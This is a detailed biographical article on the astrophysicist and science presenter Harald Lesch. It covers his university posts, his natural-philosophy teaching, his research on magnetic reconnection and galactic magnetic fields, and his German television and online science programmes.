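# Harald Lesch: astrophysicist, teacher of natural philosophy and television presenter

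## Training, university posts and the teaching of natural philosophy

Harald Lesch, born in 1960, is a German astrophysicist. He is a professor at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU Munich), teaches natural philosophy at a Jesuit college in Munich and has presented science on German public television since 1998. Most Germans know him from television. Munich made him an honorary citizen on 16 April 2026. In *Harald Lesch named an Honorary Citizen of the City of Munich* (2026), LMU put his audience in the millions and cited the television series *Leschs Kosmos* and a YouTube format on the Big Bang, the universe and life. The city also honoured his research and his work to educate the public and protect the climate and environment. He is its 68th honorary citizen and one of 19 now living.

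### From Gießen to Munich

Lesch grew up in a village in Hesse, where he read everything he could find on astronomy. At nine he wrote to NASA to ask how to become an astronaut. The reply became the title of Annick Eimer's 2021 portrait of him in the higher-education magazine *DUZ*, *Du kannst leider kein Astronaut werden, weil du eine Brille trägst* ("Unfortunately you can't become an astronaut because you wear glasses").

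The dates of Lesch's career come mainly from an online curriculum vitae at the Hochschule für Philosophie München, the Munich School of Philosophy, where he teaches philosophy. He studied physics at Gießen and Bonn from 1979 to 1984. Eimer adds philosophy as a second subject, but the curriculum vitae lists only physics and no philosophy degree, so any philosophy he studied was probably a sideline. He received his doctorate from Bonn in 1987 for a thesis on plasma in the bright centres of certain galaxies. Eimer places the doctoral work at the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy, which is also in Bonn. The two accounts are compatible, because Max Planck institutes train doctoral students but universities award the degrees.

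From 1988 to 1991 Lesch was a research fellow at the state observatory on the Königstuhl, the hill above Heidelberg. He then returned to the Max Planck Institute in Bonn, where he stayed until 1995, and was a visiting professor at the University of Toronto in 1992. In 1994 he completed his habilitation in Bonn's faculty of mathematics and natural sciences.

The habilitation is a German qualification above the doctorate. Candidates submit further substantial research and show that they can teach their subject independently. For most of the twentieth century, a German scientist could hardly become a professor without it. The rules have since loosened. Under its 2024 statutes, for instance, the Hochschule für Philosophie München accepts a junior professorship instead, or scholarly work that two outside professors judge to be equivalent. But Germany only introduced junior professorships in 2002,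 and for a physicist of Lesch's age the habilitation was the normal route to a professorship. LMU appointed him a year after he obtained it.

### The post at LMU

His professorship is in theoretical astrophysics, which uses physical theory and calculation to explain what telescopes record. His staff page at the university observatory, LMU's *Prof. Dr. Harald Lesch*, lists his areas as plasma astrophysics, public relations and the Wendelstein Observatory, the university's telescope site in the Bavarian Alps. LMU therefore counts at least some of his work with the public as part of the post.

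His exact rank is less clear. *Prof. Dr. Harald Lesch*, an entry in the directory of the Arnold Sommerfeld Center, LMU's centre for theoretical physics, lists him as "Professor (chair)". The heading of Lesch's *Astrophysik* (2026) ("Astrophysics"), the printed text of an address he gave at an LMU university service in May 2026, describes him as professor "at the chair" of astronomy and astrophysics. A German chair is a unit with its own staff, and a professor can belong to one without running it.

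Lesch has taken part in running the institute. Just after a meeting about its reorganisation, he told Eimer that outside grants had made it grow fast and that its members now had to settle which decisions doctoral students and postdocs should have a say in. He did not want it to turn into a "science factory".

Lesch still appears to be in post at LMU, though he turned 66 in July 2026, an age at which many German professors retire. LMU called him its "long-standing professor" in April that year, and in May its *Prof. Dr. Harald Lesch at the University Service on May 10* (2026) announced him as professor of astrophysics. LMU's *Harald Lesch*, a notice for his public lecture to the German Astronomical Society on 10 September, is weaker evidence because it gives only "Professor Harald Lesch", and retired professors keep that title. LMU has published no notice of his retirement. He told Eimer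 in late 2020 that the institute would have to put up with him for a while yet. Asked about his pension, he borrowed the reply of the physicist Reinhard Genzel, who had just won a Nobel Prize and said he intended to die in the saddle.

### What natural philosophy is, and who teaches it

Natural philosophy is the study of what the sciences show about nature and where their methods stop. The philosopher Hans-Dieter Mutschler gives a good short account in *Naturphilosophie* ("Natural Philosophy") (Mutschler, 2010), lecture notes for students at another Jesuit college, Sankt Georgen in Frankfurt. He places the subject at the beginning of science because it deals with methods and only indirectly with results. One of his examples is Galileo's work with balls on a sloping plane. Galileo's law holds for a ball that meets no friction, and no real ball behaves quite like that. One may believe that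 the frictionless law is the true reality behind untidy appearances, a view Mutschler calls scientific Platonism, or regard it as a simplification that lets physicists calculate. Both views predict the same experimental results, so the choice between them is philosophical.

The Munich school covers similar topics. *Wissenschaft und Philosophie* ("Science and Philosophy"), a lecture recorded with the school and sold by the audiobook service Nextory, deals with questions such as how much metaphysics one needs to do physics, and whether the sciences can know the truth or merely make better and better mistakes.

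Since 2002 Lesch has taught at the Hochschule für Philosophie München, which the Jesuit order founded in 1925 to train its own members. The order moved the school into Munich in 1971 and opened it to everybody, and it still owns and finances it. The school's statutes place natural philosophy in the core division, with metaphysics and the theory of knowledge, and list clarifying how reason relates to Christian faith as one of the school's tasks. Lesch, a Protestant, sees no conflict between religion and science, and he told Eimer that the world must be more than what can be measured.

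Accounts of his position at the school differ. The school's curriculum vitae lists him as "Professor for Philosophy of Science" since 2002. *Harald Lesch*, a biography from the Münchner Kammerspiele theatre, lists him as professor of natural philosophy from the same year. The heading to his 2026 address lists him as a *Lehrbeauftragter*, a part-time lecturer on a teaching contract.

Staff lists from the Hochschule für Philosophie München indicate that Lesch is a lecturer there rather than a professor. The school's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) ("Annual Report 2025") lists him among 18 *Lehrbeauftragte* (lecturers), with natural philosophy as his subject, for the summer term of 2025 and the following winter. He is not among the nine professors it lists. The professor in the field is Benjamin Rathgeber, who covers the philosophy of nature and of technology. The school's web page *Professuren*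 ("Professorships") lists the same nine professors.

Under the statutes, professors are full-time staff who do research, examine and sit on committees, and a permanent appointment requires clearance from the Holy See. A *Lehrbeauftragter* supplements the teaching and normally needs only a relevant degree and an aptitude for teaching. An honorary professorship, which is also part-time, could have explained the title of professor, but the annual report describes a colleague in the same list as an honorary professor and does not describe Lesch that way. Its list of former professors includes Christian Kummer for natural philosophy but not Lesch.

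The most likely explanation is that Lesch holds the title of professor through his post at LMU and keeps it when he lectures at the school. In a press release, Hochschule für Philosophie München's *Einladung* (2025) ("Invitation"), the school combined the titles of lecturer and professor, calling him a "Lehrbeauftragter Professor" for natural philosophy and for questions at the limits of physics. The lists describe 2025 and 2026, though, and his terms may have been different when he started in 2002.

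### A small brain and a large universe

In a 2008 podcast for the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Lesch explained that he had taken on natural philosophy as a second subject because thinking itself interested him. According to DLR's summary, *Mich interessieren die abstrusen Dinge* (2008) ("It's the abstruse things that interest me"), he had never got over his surprise that a mind inside a skull can think its way out into the endless distances of space. Two days after the podcast's release, he was due to lecture on "Materie und Bewusstsein" ("Matter and Consciousness") in DLR's astronomy seminar.

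Lesch was still asking the question 18 years later. On 10 May 2026, he began his address at the university service in St. Markus, a church in central Munich, by asking how a creature with 1.5 kilograms of thinking apparatus comes to have ideas about the whole cosmos. He answered in several steps.

Astrophysics depends on the assumption that the laws physicists find on Earth also hold in space. Without it, nobody could say anything sensible about distant objects. Fortunately, space is so empty that light crosses billions of light years without being absorbed. The rest is measurement, which extends knowledge well beyond the senses.

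Dark matter was his main example. It neither gives off nor absorbs light, and it is five or six times as abundant as luminous matter. Astronomers infer it because light bends in places where there seems to be nothing, and according to Einstein's general theory of relativity, only mass can bend it. Lesch had just visited the Gran Sasso laboratory, 1,400 metres under the mountains of central Italy, where physicists are trying to detect a single particle of dark matter in a tank of liquid xenon. They have made their instruments a million times more sensitive but have still not found one. He told the congregation that the inference was strong but that direct evidence was missing.

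Lesch held that only measurements count as knowledge in astrophysics, not opinions, and that a theory must be rejected if its predictions fail. He applied the same rule to the question that a church audience might most want answered. The universe we have depended on fixed laws and on starting conditions that could have been different, and he said astrophysics cannot determine whether this was due to chance, fine-tuning or somebody's intention.

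Lesch is less careful at the end. Asked whether it could have come about in another way, he replied, "A very clear no," and added that we really do live in the best of all possible worlds. This seems to conflict with his remark about starting conditions and with the September lecture. According to the LMU notice, a universe rewound to its beginning would unfold very differently the second time. The statements can be reconciled if his "no" means only that no other combination of laws and conditions would have led to us. But the phrase about the best possible world comes from the philosopher Leibniz, and no instrument could test the claim, so by Lesch's own rule it falls outside astrophysics.

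The rule itself also faces a philosophical objection. Lesch heard a version of it in November 2025, when he discussed the philosopher Friedrich Schelling with Wilhelm Vossenkuhl, an emeritus professor of philosophy at LMU, at the Catholic Academy in Bavaria. According to the academy's magazine zur debatte (2026), Lesch admired Schelling for resisting the idea that one explains nature by adding up its parts. He argued that order arises from instability, through the interplay of the parts with the conditions around them, and that although the laws of nature are timeless, the world they produce cannot run backwards. Vossenkuhl went further, saying that scientists make theoretical decisions long before they measure anything, so thinking is a precondition of knowledge and does not merely follow it. Lesch's address supports this point, because an astronomer has to assume that the same laws hold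 everywhere before interpreting the first measurement, however well later measurements support that assumption.

### A university without subjects

Both men complained that evening that physics, chemistry, biology and the social sciences each deal with only a part of nature. Lesch had already proposed a remedy in late 2020, when Eimer asked him to design his ideal university. He put it in the middle of a city, where people are, and gave students two years to try different fields before settling. After that he would abolish the separation of subjects, which in his view has created intellectual monocultures and left society short of knowledge to guide it. He wanted artists there, and historians next to natural scientists, because so much of natural science is about origins. The law faculty would be close by, because he could think of no more exciting question than how the laws of nature differ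 from laws made by people and gods.

Lesch's wish list, published in a magazine, overlooks an obvious need for some people to learn plasma physics thoroughly before they can discuss it with lawyers. Lesch learned it by the most traditional route in Germany, and began teaching philosophy only after he held a chair in his own subject. His proposed two years of orientation would be much easier to introduce than the abolition of subjects, and would leave room for specialists.

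Lesch objected to the growing pressure for applied research, arguing that a society that pays for universities can expect something it does not already produce for itself. He thought researchers should explore the unknown but had a duty to come back and report. He described himself as a teacher "in the lecture hall, on television, on the internet, in books."

Lesch has been on the board of trustees of the Deutsches Museum, Munich's museum of science and technology, since 2015. In the summer term of 2026 he also co-hosted a weekly lecture series at Hochschule München, the city's university of applied sciences, which anyone could attend in person or online. *HM-Lectures for Future* (2026), the programme for the series, lists him alongside design students for a session on energy consumption.

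## Research on magnetic fields and hot gas in space

Most of the ordinary gas in the universe is plasma, gas whose atoms have split into ions and electrons. Plasma conducts electricity so well that it carries its magnetic field with it. When the gas collides or swirls, it squeezes and stretches the field, storing energy in it. *Galactic Dynamos and Galactic Winds* (Beck, 2007) estimates that the magnetic energy in the spiral galaxy NGC 6946 is about ten times the energy of its ionised gas. Much of Lesch's research is about how this magnetic energy is converted into heat or accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light.

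His 1987 doctoral thesis was titled *Nonlinear Plasma Processes in Active Galactic Nuclei*. Nonlinear processes are those in which a disturbance becomes strong enough to change the plasma it passes through. An active galactic nucleus is the unusually bright core of a galaxy, where a supermassive black hole draws in gas. Müller (2007) explained in *Aktive Galaktische Kerne* ("Active Galactic Nuclei") that the surrounding galaxy supplies the material. These cores are among the most luminous objects in the universe, according to *Dr. Dominika Wylezalek*, a prizewinner profile by the DFG, Germany's main research funder.

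The Max Planck Society awarded Lesch its Otto Hahn Medal for the thesis in 1988. The society gives the medal to up to 30 young scientists a year for work connected with their dissertations (Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, *Jonas Puchmayr and Philipp Ulbl awarded the Otto Hahn Medal*, 2025).

### Magnetic reconnection

In the 1990s Lesch worked on magnetic reconnection, in which field lines break, rejoin in a new arrangement and release energy. The induction equation shows when this can happen. It describes how a magnetic field B changes in a plasma moving at velocity v:

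∂B/∂t = ∇ × (v × B) − (c²/4π) ∇ × (η ∇ × B)

Here c is the speed of light and η is the plasma's electrical resistivity. The transport term, ∇ × (v × B), describes gas carrying its field along. If this were the only term, the field lines would move as if frozen into the gas and could never break. The resistive term, which contains η, describes the field leaking through the gas while electric currents turn its energy into heat.

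If the field varies over a distance L, the transport term is roughly vB/L and the resistive term roughly DB/L², where D = c²η/4π, so the transport term is larger by a factor of vL/D. In *The galactic dynamo effect due to Parker-shearing instability of magnetic flux tubes*, Hanasz and Lesch (1997) take v as the Alfvén speed, the speed at which magnetic disturbances travel along field lines, and put this factor at 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ for galactic gas. Physicists can therefore ignore the resistive term almost everywhere.

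Physicists cannot ignore electrical resistance where the gas pushes together magnetic fields that point in opposite directions. The field then reverses across a thin layer, and the resistive term grows with the inverse square of the layer's thickness. Such a sharp change in the field also requires a strong electric current, so they call the layer a current sheet. The current heats each unit of volume at the rate Q = j²/σ, where j is the current density and σ the conductivity. Halving the thickness doubles j and quadruples Q.

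A thin sheet is not enough to make reconnection fast. In a standard steady-state model, opposing magnetic fields enter the sheet at about 2/√R times the Alfvén speed, where R is essentially the ratio vL/D. For R = 10¹⁵, they enter at less than a ten-millionth of the Alfvén speed.

Lesch and his colleagues relied on an effect in which the current raises the resistance. As the sheet gets thinner, the electrons carrying the current must drift faster past the ions. Above a critical speed, they set off plasma waves, which scatter the electrons far more often than ordinary collisions do. This "anomalous" resistivity speeds up the release of energy by many orders of magnitude. The rejoined field lines are sharply bent, and as they straighten they throw hot plasma out of the sheet, making room for more field to flow in.

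### Heating gas in the Milky Way's halo

In 1994 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia awarded Lesch the Bennigsen-Foerder Prize, worth the equivalent of €75,000, for work on how magnetic reconnection heats fast gas clouds. The prize supported F. Zimmer, a radio astronomer in Bonn and first author of the resulting paper, published in a journal in 1997. Lesch's curriculum vitae at the Hochschule für Philosophie München lists his television awards but not this prize or the Otto Hahn Medal.

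In *Dissipation of Magnetic Fields in the Galactic Halo* (1996), Zimmer, Lesch and Birk tried to explain hot spots that the X-ray satellite ROSAT had found at the edges of some hydrogen clouds. These clouds fall towards the Milky Way's disc through its halo, the thin gas above and below the disc. The hot spots have temperatures of a few million degrees, but the clouds arrive at about 100 kilometres per second, and a proton at that speed carries only enough energy for roughly 600,000 degrees.

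Zimmer and colleagues proposed that the magnetic field transfers energy from a dense cloud to the thin gas at the cloud's edge, which has far fewer particles. As the cloud falls, it compresses and tangles the field until opposed field lines meet and reconnect. If the cloud is ten times as dense as the gas at its edge, the available energy is enough to heat that gas to about six million degrees.

They simulated a two-dimensional slice rather than a whole cloud. In it, plasma flows pressed two opposed magnetic fields together, and they set the resistivity to zero wherever the current stayed below a critical value. The main run started with a field of 17 microgauss, about 30,000 times weaker than the Earth's, and gas at 900,000 K with 0.01 particles per cubic centimetre. The fields reconnected, plasma shot out at 50 to 60% of the Alfvén speed, and the temperature reached a few million degrees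 within an hour and a half.

The field's pressure, B²/8π, limits the temperature. Setting it equal to the gas pressure nkT, where n is the number of particles per cubic centimetre and k is Boltzmann's constant, gives:

B²/8π = (1.7 × 10⁻⁵)² / 25.1 ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻¹¹ erg per cubic centimetre

T = 1.15 × 10⁻¹¹ / (0.01 × 1.38 × 10⁻¹⁶) ≈ 8.3 million K

Like the paper, this calculation includes only the pressure of the electrons. If the protons become equally hot, the limit falls to about 4.2 million K. Both figures are consistent with the X-ray observations.

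The result depends heavily on density. The ionised layer that the clouds were supposed to hit is much cooler than 900,000 K, so Zimmer and colleagues also tried gas at 250 K with 22.5 particles per cubic centimetre. With the same field, the limit drops to about 3,700 K, and the simulated gas rose above 2,000 K. Both temperatures are far too low for X-rays. Reconnection can therefore explain the hot spots only where the gas is very thin, and in the successful run that gas was already close to a million degrees.

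Hot gas also loses energy by radiating and by conducting heat away. Zimmer and colleagues found that, even at the highest possible cooling rate, radiation would take about 10¹⁰ times as long to cool the thin gas as reconnection took to heat it, and about 1,000 times as long for the dense gas. Conduction was also more than 1,000 times slower than heating, provided the temperature changed over distances greater than about 0.05 parsecs (0.16 light years). The observed hot regions are much larger than that. The team concluded that neither process could stop the gas from reaching the limit set by the magnetic pressure.

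The weak point is the difference in scale between the simulation and the region where cloud and halo meet. The simulation's unit of length was about 15,000 kilometres, slightly more than the Earth's diameter, while the region is about four parsecs across, some eight billion times larger. The conduction estimate combines the heating rate in the small simulated slice with the size of the whole region, so it assumes that current sheets heat all of it at that rate. Zimmer and colleagues expected a huge number of sheets to form but simulated only one small area.

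They estimated that reconnection would release about 10³³ ergs per second, ten times the observed X-ray output of 10³². But the values they list (a field of 10 microgauss, an area of four by four parsecs, a speed of 10 kilometres per second and an efficiency of 10%) give only about 6 × 10³¹ ergs per second, which is close to the observed output and leaves no margin.

### Other explanations of the hot gas

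Later reviewers treated reconnection as a possible heat source. Beck listed it among the processes that can heat halo gas, and Haverkorn (2010) wrote in *The magneto-ionic medium in the Milky Way* that infalling clouds "may be a source of heating" through reconnection.

Jelínek and Hensler (2011), in *The collisions of high-velocity clouds with the galactic halo*, were more critical. They thought it "far more realistic" that the clouds sweep up halo gas that is already hot. To explain the hot gas in the halo as a whole, they favoured stellar winds and supernovae in the disc, which push hot gas upwards. They also listed gas that heats up as it falls into a growing galaxy and gas heated by shock waves in the wider cosmic web.

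In the earlier model, Zimmer and colleagues placed the clouds about 1,500 parsecs away. Jelínek and Hensler objected that astronomers find no such fast clouds close to the disc. This objection is serious, although their own simulation started a cloud only 1,250 parsecs above the disc. They also wrote that nobody had measured a magnetic field in such a cloud, but the 1996 paper cites a 1991 measurement of about 11 microgauss in one.

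Jelínek and Hensler suggested that plasma waves from the collision heat the halo. Their simulation produced such waves, but its induction equation had no resistive term, so it could not test whether reconnection heats the halo instead.

Somewhat cooler halo gas, at a few hundred thousand degrees, offers another way to compare heating processes. In *O VI, N V, and C IV in the Galactic Halo*, Indebetouw and Shull compared models of several processes, each of which produces different proportions of highly ionised oxygen, nitrogen and carbon. These included a "galactic fountain", in which supernova-heated gas rises, cools and falls back, as well as shock waves, conduction between hot and cold gas, and turbulent mixing. They did not model reconnection, so its defenders would need to calculate the proportions it produces before such data could support or contradict it.

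Supernovae are the simpler explanation for most of the hot halo, since they are known to supply hot gas over large areas. Reconnection could still cause extra heating where a cloud hits thin, magnetised gas.

### How cosmic rays could strengthen a galaxy's field

Reconnection destroys magnetic energy, but Lesch proposed that it also helps build up the magnetic fields of galaxies. The inner parts of a galaxy complete an orbit sooner than the outer parts, which stretches field lines that point outwards from the centre into lines that run around the disc. To keep the field growing, something has to turn part of this circular field back into an outward one. In the standard theory, the alpha-omega dynamo, turbulent gas does this as the Coriolis force twists it. Critics argued in 1992 that small, tangled fields would grow quickly and suppress the turbulence long before the large-scale field became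 strong.

The American physicist Eugene Parker suggested that cosmic rays could drive the process instead. These fast charged particles exert pressure but weigh almost nothing. Lesch and the Polish astronomer Michał Hanasz developed the idea in a series of papers.

In their model, cosmic rays inflate part of a magnetic flux tube, a bundle of field lines running around the disc. The inflated part rises like a bubble while heavier gas slides down the field lines on either side. The Coriolis force then twists the rising loop sideways until it presses against a neighbouring tube, and the two reconnect. The upper pieces drift into the halo. The lower ones stay in the disc and now point partly towards or away from the galaxy's centre, so rotation can stretch them and strengthen the circular field again.

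Hanasz and Lesch estimated the new radial field as 4Δr/λ times the original circular field, where Δr is the sideways displacement and λ is the wavelength along the tube. A displacement of a tenth of a wavelength would produce a radial field 40% as strong as the circular one. Parker had expected single tubes to pinch off closed loops, which could rotate freely. Hanasz and Lesch thought neighbouring tubes were more likely to join, and calculated that cosmic rays could twist the field enough without closed loops.

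They based these estimates on geometry and did not simulate a galaxy. The model predicted that the field left in the disc turns opposite to the direction expected from the Coriolis force, which could explain an odd result in a 1995 simulation by other researchers. The predicted heating also agreed with X-ray observations of nearby galaxies, but this is weaker support because supernovae heat the same gas.

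Reviewers disagreed about how well the standard dynamo theory explained galactic magnetic fields. Beck thought a standard dynamo could build large-scale fields in about a billion years, and that cosmic-ray loops and reconnection could speed this up. Haverkorn reported that researchers considered the simplest version unable to reach the observed field strengths. In the more recent *Auriga* galaxy simulations, described in *Fast Radio Bursts as Probes of Magnetic Fields in Galaxies* (2022), small-scale turbulence builds up strong fields within about 1.5 billion years of the Big Bang, and rotation strengthens them later. Cosmic-ray loops may therefore speed up a galactic dynamo without being essential to it.

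### Magnetic fields between galaxies

In 1999 Lesch, Philipp Kronberg and Ulrich Hopp proposed that early galaxies had magnetised the space between galaxies. In their account, bursts of star formation drove gas out of these galaxies, and the gas carried its magnetic field with it. Beck accepted that this was possible but considered the role of present-day galaxies unclear.

The proposal requires galaxies to have acquired strong fields early. *Magnolia* (2026) describes a simulated galaxy that already has a strong, orderly field at redshift 9, about 550 million years after the Big Bang. The simulation used only one starting field, and a weaker one would probably have delayed the growth. The result makes early strong fields more plausible, but does not establish how much of the field escaped from the galaxy. Magnetic fields might even help gas to leave. *On the origin of magnetic driven winds*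 (2019) describes a simulation of a galaxy like the Milky Way in which magnetic pressure drove a large outflow.

### Recent work on cosmic rays

Lesch has also worked on galaxy clusters, the largest objects that gravity holds together. He supervised Julius Donnert's dissertation on magnetic fields and cosmic rays in these clusters, which won the German Astronomical Society's dissertation award, as the science news service idw reported.

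Lesch was still publishing research in the 2020s. *CRESCENDO* (2022), which he wrote with Böss, Steinwandel and colleagues, presents a program for following cosmic rays in simulated galaxy clusters. Each simulated parcel of gas is at least 10⁶⁰ times as heavy as a proton, so the program cannot track single particles. It records how many electrons and protons each parcel contains in different ranges of momentum, then updates the numbers as shock waves accelerate the particles and the electrons lose energy by radiating.

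Böss and colleagues tested the program on a simulated collision between two clusters. Shock waves in such collisions accelerate electrons, which produce long arcs of radio emission. The same shocks should accelerate protons, which should produce gamma rays, but the Fermi space telescope has not detected the expected signal. Its observations limit the energy of the protons to a few per cent of the heat energy of the gas. The direction of the magnetic field may partly explain this, because shocks that travel roughly along the field are best at accelerating protons, while those that travel across it are best at accelerating electrons.

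Other researchers have since extended the program. In *CRESCENDO II*, Karner, Böss and colleagues (2026) added cosmic rays from supernova remnants and more of the ways particles lose energy. They also replaced an approximation that treated every particle as moving at almost the speed of light, which had made the results less accurate for slower particles. Lesch is not a co-author, but the paper cites later work by Hanasz on how cosmic rays affect galaxies. According to Karner and colleagues, interest in including cosmic rays in galaxy simulations has grown over the past decade, especially because their pressure can help drive gas out of galaxies.

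## Television, online video and awards

In 1998, Lesch began presenting *alpha-Centauri*, a television series on astronomy. Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), Bavaria's public broadcaster, made the series for its educational channel until 2007. It ran to about 217 episodes of 15 minutes, each addressing a single question.

Lesch began with the question of why we do astronomy at all. In the early years he mostly took on things a curious viewer might ask, such as what a black hole is, whether we are alone in the universe or whether there is schnapps in space. (Some of the gas clouds between the stars do contain alcohol.) By 2007 he had moved on to more obscure subjects, such as the neutron star Geminga. He also covered topics outside his own field, including how to date rocks and whether we need nuclear fusion. BR repeated episodes overnight in *Space Night*, among chill-out music and pictures of the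 Earth from space.

Lesch presented on a bare set without computer graphics, relying on words and gestures. The German Physical Society (DPG) defended this style when it announced a medal for him in July 2005. In the press release, *Edelmetall für Harald Lesch* (2005) ("Precious Metal for Harald Lesch"), the society complained that computer-generated images had often become an end in themselves. It argued that such images are supposed to help viewers but often imply that viewers cannot think for themselves, because ready-made pictures leave no room for imagination.

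This argument is stronger for black holes, because an animation can leave viewers with the false impression that they have seen one. It is weaker for the twisted field lines in Lesch's own research, which are hard to follow without a drawing, and a viewer who imagines them wrongly has no way of noticing. The DPG cited no evidence from viewers. A bare set is also cheap, which probably suited an educational channel.

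### Conversations with a philosopher and a theologian

BR soon paired Lesch with other scholars for discussion programmes. The Eduard Rhein Foundation, which chose him for its cultural award, dates *Lesch & Co.* to 2001–2006 and *Denker des Abendlandes* ("Thinkers of the Western World") to 2005 onwards. In both, he discussed philosophy with the LMU philosopher Wilhelm Vossenkuhl. The two were still debating Schelling in 2025. In *Alpha bis Omega* ("Alpha to Omega"), from 2003 to 2008, Lesch and the Catholic theologian Thomas Schwartz discussed where religion and science agree and contradict each other.

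In *alpha-Centauri* Lesch asked and answered the questions himself. Vossenkuhl and Schwartz could object, and they came from subjects where measurement does not settle arguments. ZDF, a national public broadcaster, reunited Lesch and Schwartz in 2022 in *Lesch sieht Schwartz*. The title is a pun on the German for taking a gloomy view. Weber and Lesch (2022) published a newspaper interview about the programme under the same title.

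### Two programmes called "Leschs Kosmos"

Lesch moved to ZDF in 2008 to present the science magazine *Abenteuer Forschung* ("Adventure Research"), succeeding Joachim Bublath. An article on science television in *Quarterly* treated him as a sign that the line between television and research was blurring. Lesch was working as a professor and a presenter at the same time, whereas the well-known presenter Hoimar von Ditfurth had been a professor before his television career.

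Sources disagree about when *Leschs Kosmos* ("Lesch's Cosmos") began, because ZDF used the title for two different programmes. ZDF's 2018 brochure *Wissenschaft in ZDF und 3sat* ("Science on ZDF and 3sat") dates Lesch's first *Abenteuer Forschung* to 3 September 2008 and its renaming as *Leschs Kosmos* to 2014. But the Eduard Rhein Foundation describes a quarter-hour *Leschs Kosmos* on the smaller channel ZDFneo from 2010, which became *Frag den Lesch* ("Ask Lesch") in 2013. No other source gives 2013 for that change, but it is plausible, since ZDF would have needed the title back by 2014. ZDF added to the confusion by celebrating ten years of *Leschs Kosmos* in 2018, counting the years under the old name.

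| Programme | Channel | Dates | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lesch & Co.* | BR | 2001–2006 | Conversations with Vossenkuhl |
| *Abenteuer Forschung* | ZDF | 2008–2014 | Science magazine |
| *Leschs Kosmos* (first use of the title) | ZDFneo | 2010–2013 | 15 minutes |
| *Frag den Lesch* | ZDFneo | 2013–2017 | The same programme, renamed |
| *Leschs Kosmos* (second use) | ZDF | 2014 to at least 2023 | Monthly, about half an hour, one subject |
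| *Terra X Lesch & Co* | YouTube | Since 2016 | Weekly, 5–10 minutes |
| *Terra X Harald Lesch* | ZDF | Since 2024 | Filmed on location |

The quarter-hour programme ran to 261 episodes, according to Movie Browser's *Ask Lesch*, a programme database entry and so a weaker source. The monthly *Leschs Kosmos* still had that name on 24 October 2023, when MIRMI (2023), the robotics institute of the Technical University of Munich, announced an edition with its nursing robot. *Terra X Harald Lesch* is probably its successor. ZDF showed *Leschs Kosmos* on Tuesdays at 22.45 in 2018, and a programme notice from ZDF (2026) lists the newer series at the same time on Tuesday, 22 September 2026.

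### How he prepares and presents

Lesch told ZDF in 2018 that he often lectures on a subject, sometimes for a whole semester, before he presents it on television. This gives him a template to think with. If he knows nothing about a subject, he resists at first and then enjoys working out how to approach it.

Lesch told UBTaktuell, the University of Bayreuth's magazine, in 2024 that recording a monthly programme takes him two or three days. The editors prepare the subject with him beforehand. He said he could not spend more time on it because he is a full-time professor. ZDF credited three authors and a head of production for a 28-minute edition of *Leschs Kosmos* in 2018, so the programme is only partly Lesch's own work. He said he was amazed every time at what the team made of the studio recordings and films.

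Lesch's first rule is to stick to one issue and leave the rest for next time. He cited the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 20% of the effort produces 80% of the effect, and said he was no perfectionist. He also asks himself why anyone should want to listen, and drops the subject if he cannot find a reason. Eimer described his manner as a mixture of lecturing, commenting and putting things in context. He told her that a message gets through only in short sentences, repeated again and again, and named Franz Müntefering, a Social Democratic politician famous for clipped phrases, as his model.

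Leaving things out did little harm in *alpha-Centauri*, because there was nearly always another episode, but it is riskier in a programme that covers a large social question in one evening. A *Leschs Kosmos* edition of November 2018 was about whether society was becoming more brutal. According to ZDF's summary, there have never been so few wars and murders, and statistics prove it. Researchers dispute how much can be learned from such figures about the long run. The half-hour programme also covered gladiators, medieval executions and the moral sense of toddlers, which left little time for that dispute.

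### The Terra X films

Since 2009 Lesch has also presented *Faszination Universum* ("Fascinating Universe"), two films a year for *Terra X*, ZDF's documentary brand. *Terra X* airs on Sundays at 19.30 and is known for striking pictures, re-enactments and elaborate computer animation. Within four years of DPG's press release, Lesch was presenting the kind of film DPG had criticised. He saw these films as a different genre, telling ZDF that a Sunday audience wants a big story. He compared *Faszination Universum* to a long newspaper essay that goes less deep than *Leschs Kosmos*.

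Lesch has made other *Terra X* films with Dirk Steffens, a wildlife film-maker who prefers to prepare as little as possible and most enjoys explaining a lion as it walks towards him. Steffens described their pairing as a conversation between theory and practice.

In May and June 2025 ZDF showed three films called *Die großen Fragen* ("The Big Questions"). An interview about them (ZDF, 2025) is a good example of how Lesch argues on air. He expected aliens to look like us, because the laws of nature apply everywhere and there are reasons we look the way we do. Worms or creatures that live on methane would have no reason to be here, he said, since our atmosphere would poison them. He added that we should be careful, because nobody can open a window in a spaceship.

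The joke makes the argument easy to remember, but the argument doesn't show that visitors would look like us. To breathe our air, they would need a chemistry suited to oxygen, but not two legs and a face. Octopuses also need oxygen, and their bodies are very different from ours. The idea that evolution elsewhere would produce beings like us is also hard to reconcile with his September 2026 lecture on a rewound universe.

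### Online video and filming on location

ZDF launched *Terra X Lesch & Co* on YouTube in 2016, and in 2018 it was posting a new video every Wednesday afternoon. The crew recorded in a basement of ZDF's Bavarian studios that had once stored props and experiments for an older science show. The basement held two sets the crew could switch between quickly, a study and a working laboratory. The graphics were simple and sometimes ironic, so that lay viewers could follow them. This style was a compromise between the empty set of *alpha-Centauri* and the animations of *Terra X*.

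Viewers could also respond online, and Eimer mentions a format called *Harald kommentiert Kommentare* ("Harald Comments on Comments"). Lesch does not follow social media, partly to protect himself, and relies on his editors to tell him what kind of video is popular. On 17 June 2026 he made his first live appearance on ZDF's channel on the streaming platform Twitch, as ZDF (2026) announced.

*Terra X Harald Lesch* changed Lesch's role more than YouTube did. ZDF describes the series on its web page as getting out of the studio and into real life. Lesch now visits researchers and interviews them, and ZDF publishes some of the conversations as separate videos of five to fourteen minutes. In 2026 he sat on a tree trunk with the forest researcher Jörg Müller and talked about bark beetles and dead wood. He also discussed deaths from heat with the physician Claudia Traidl-Hoffmann. His visit to the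 Gran Sasso laboratory produced two of these videos. In one, the physicist Karoline Schäffner explains how the rock above the laboratory keeps out cosmic particles.

The videos make it easier for viewers to check what they hear, because they name the specialists and let them speak for themselves. In *alpha-Centauri*, viewers had to trust Lesch to report other people's research correctly. However, the titles have become more assertive. Those of *alpha-Centauri* were questions, while the two parts of the November 2026 film described in ZDF's *Der Traum vom besseren Menschen* ("The Dream of the Better Human") are called "The Lie of Self-Optimisation" and "The Truth about the Master Plan for Humans". Yet ZDF's own description places much of what the industry sells in a scientific grey area, which is hardly the same as a lie. In the film, Lesch visits laboratories and operating theatres and meets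 doctors who are treating a paralysed patient with a brain-computer interface.

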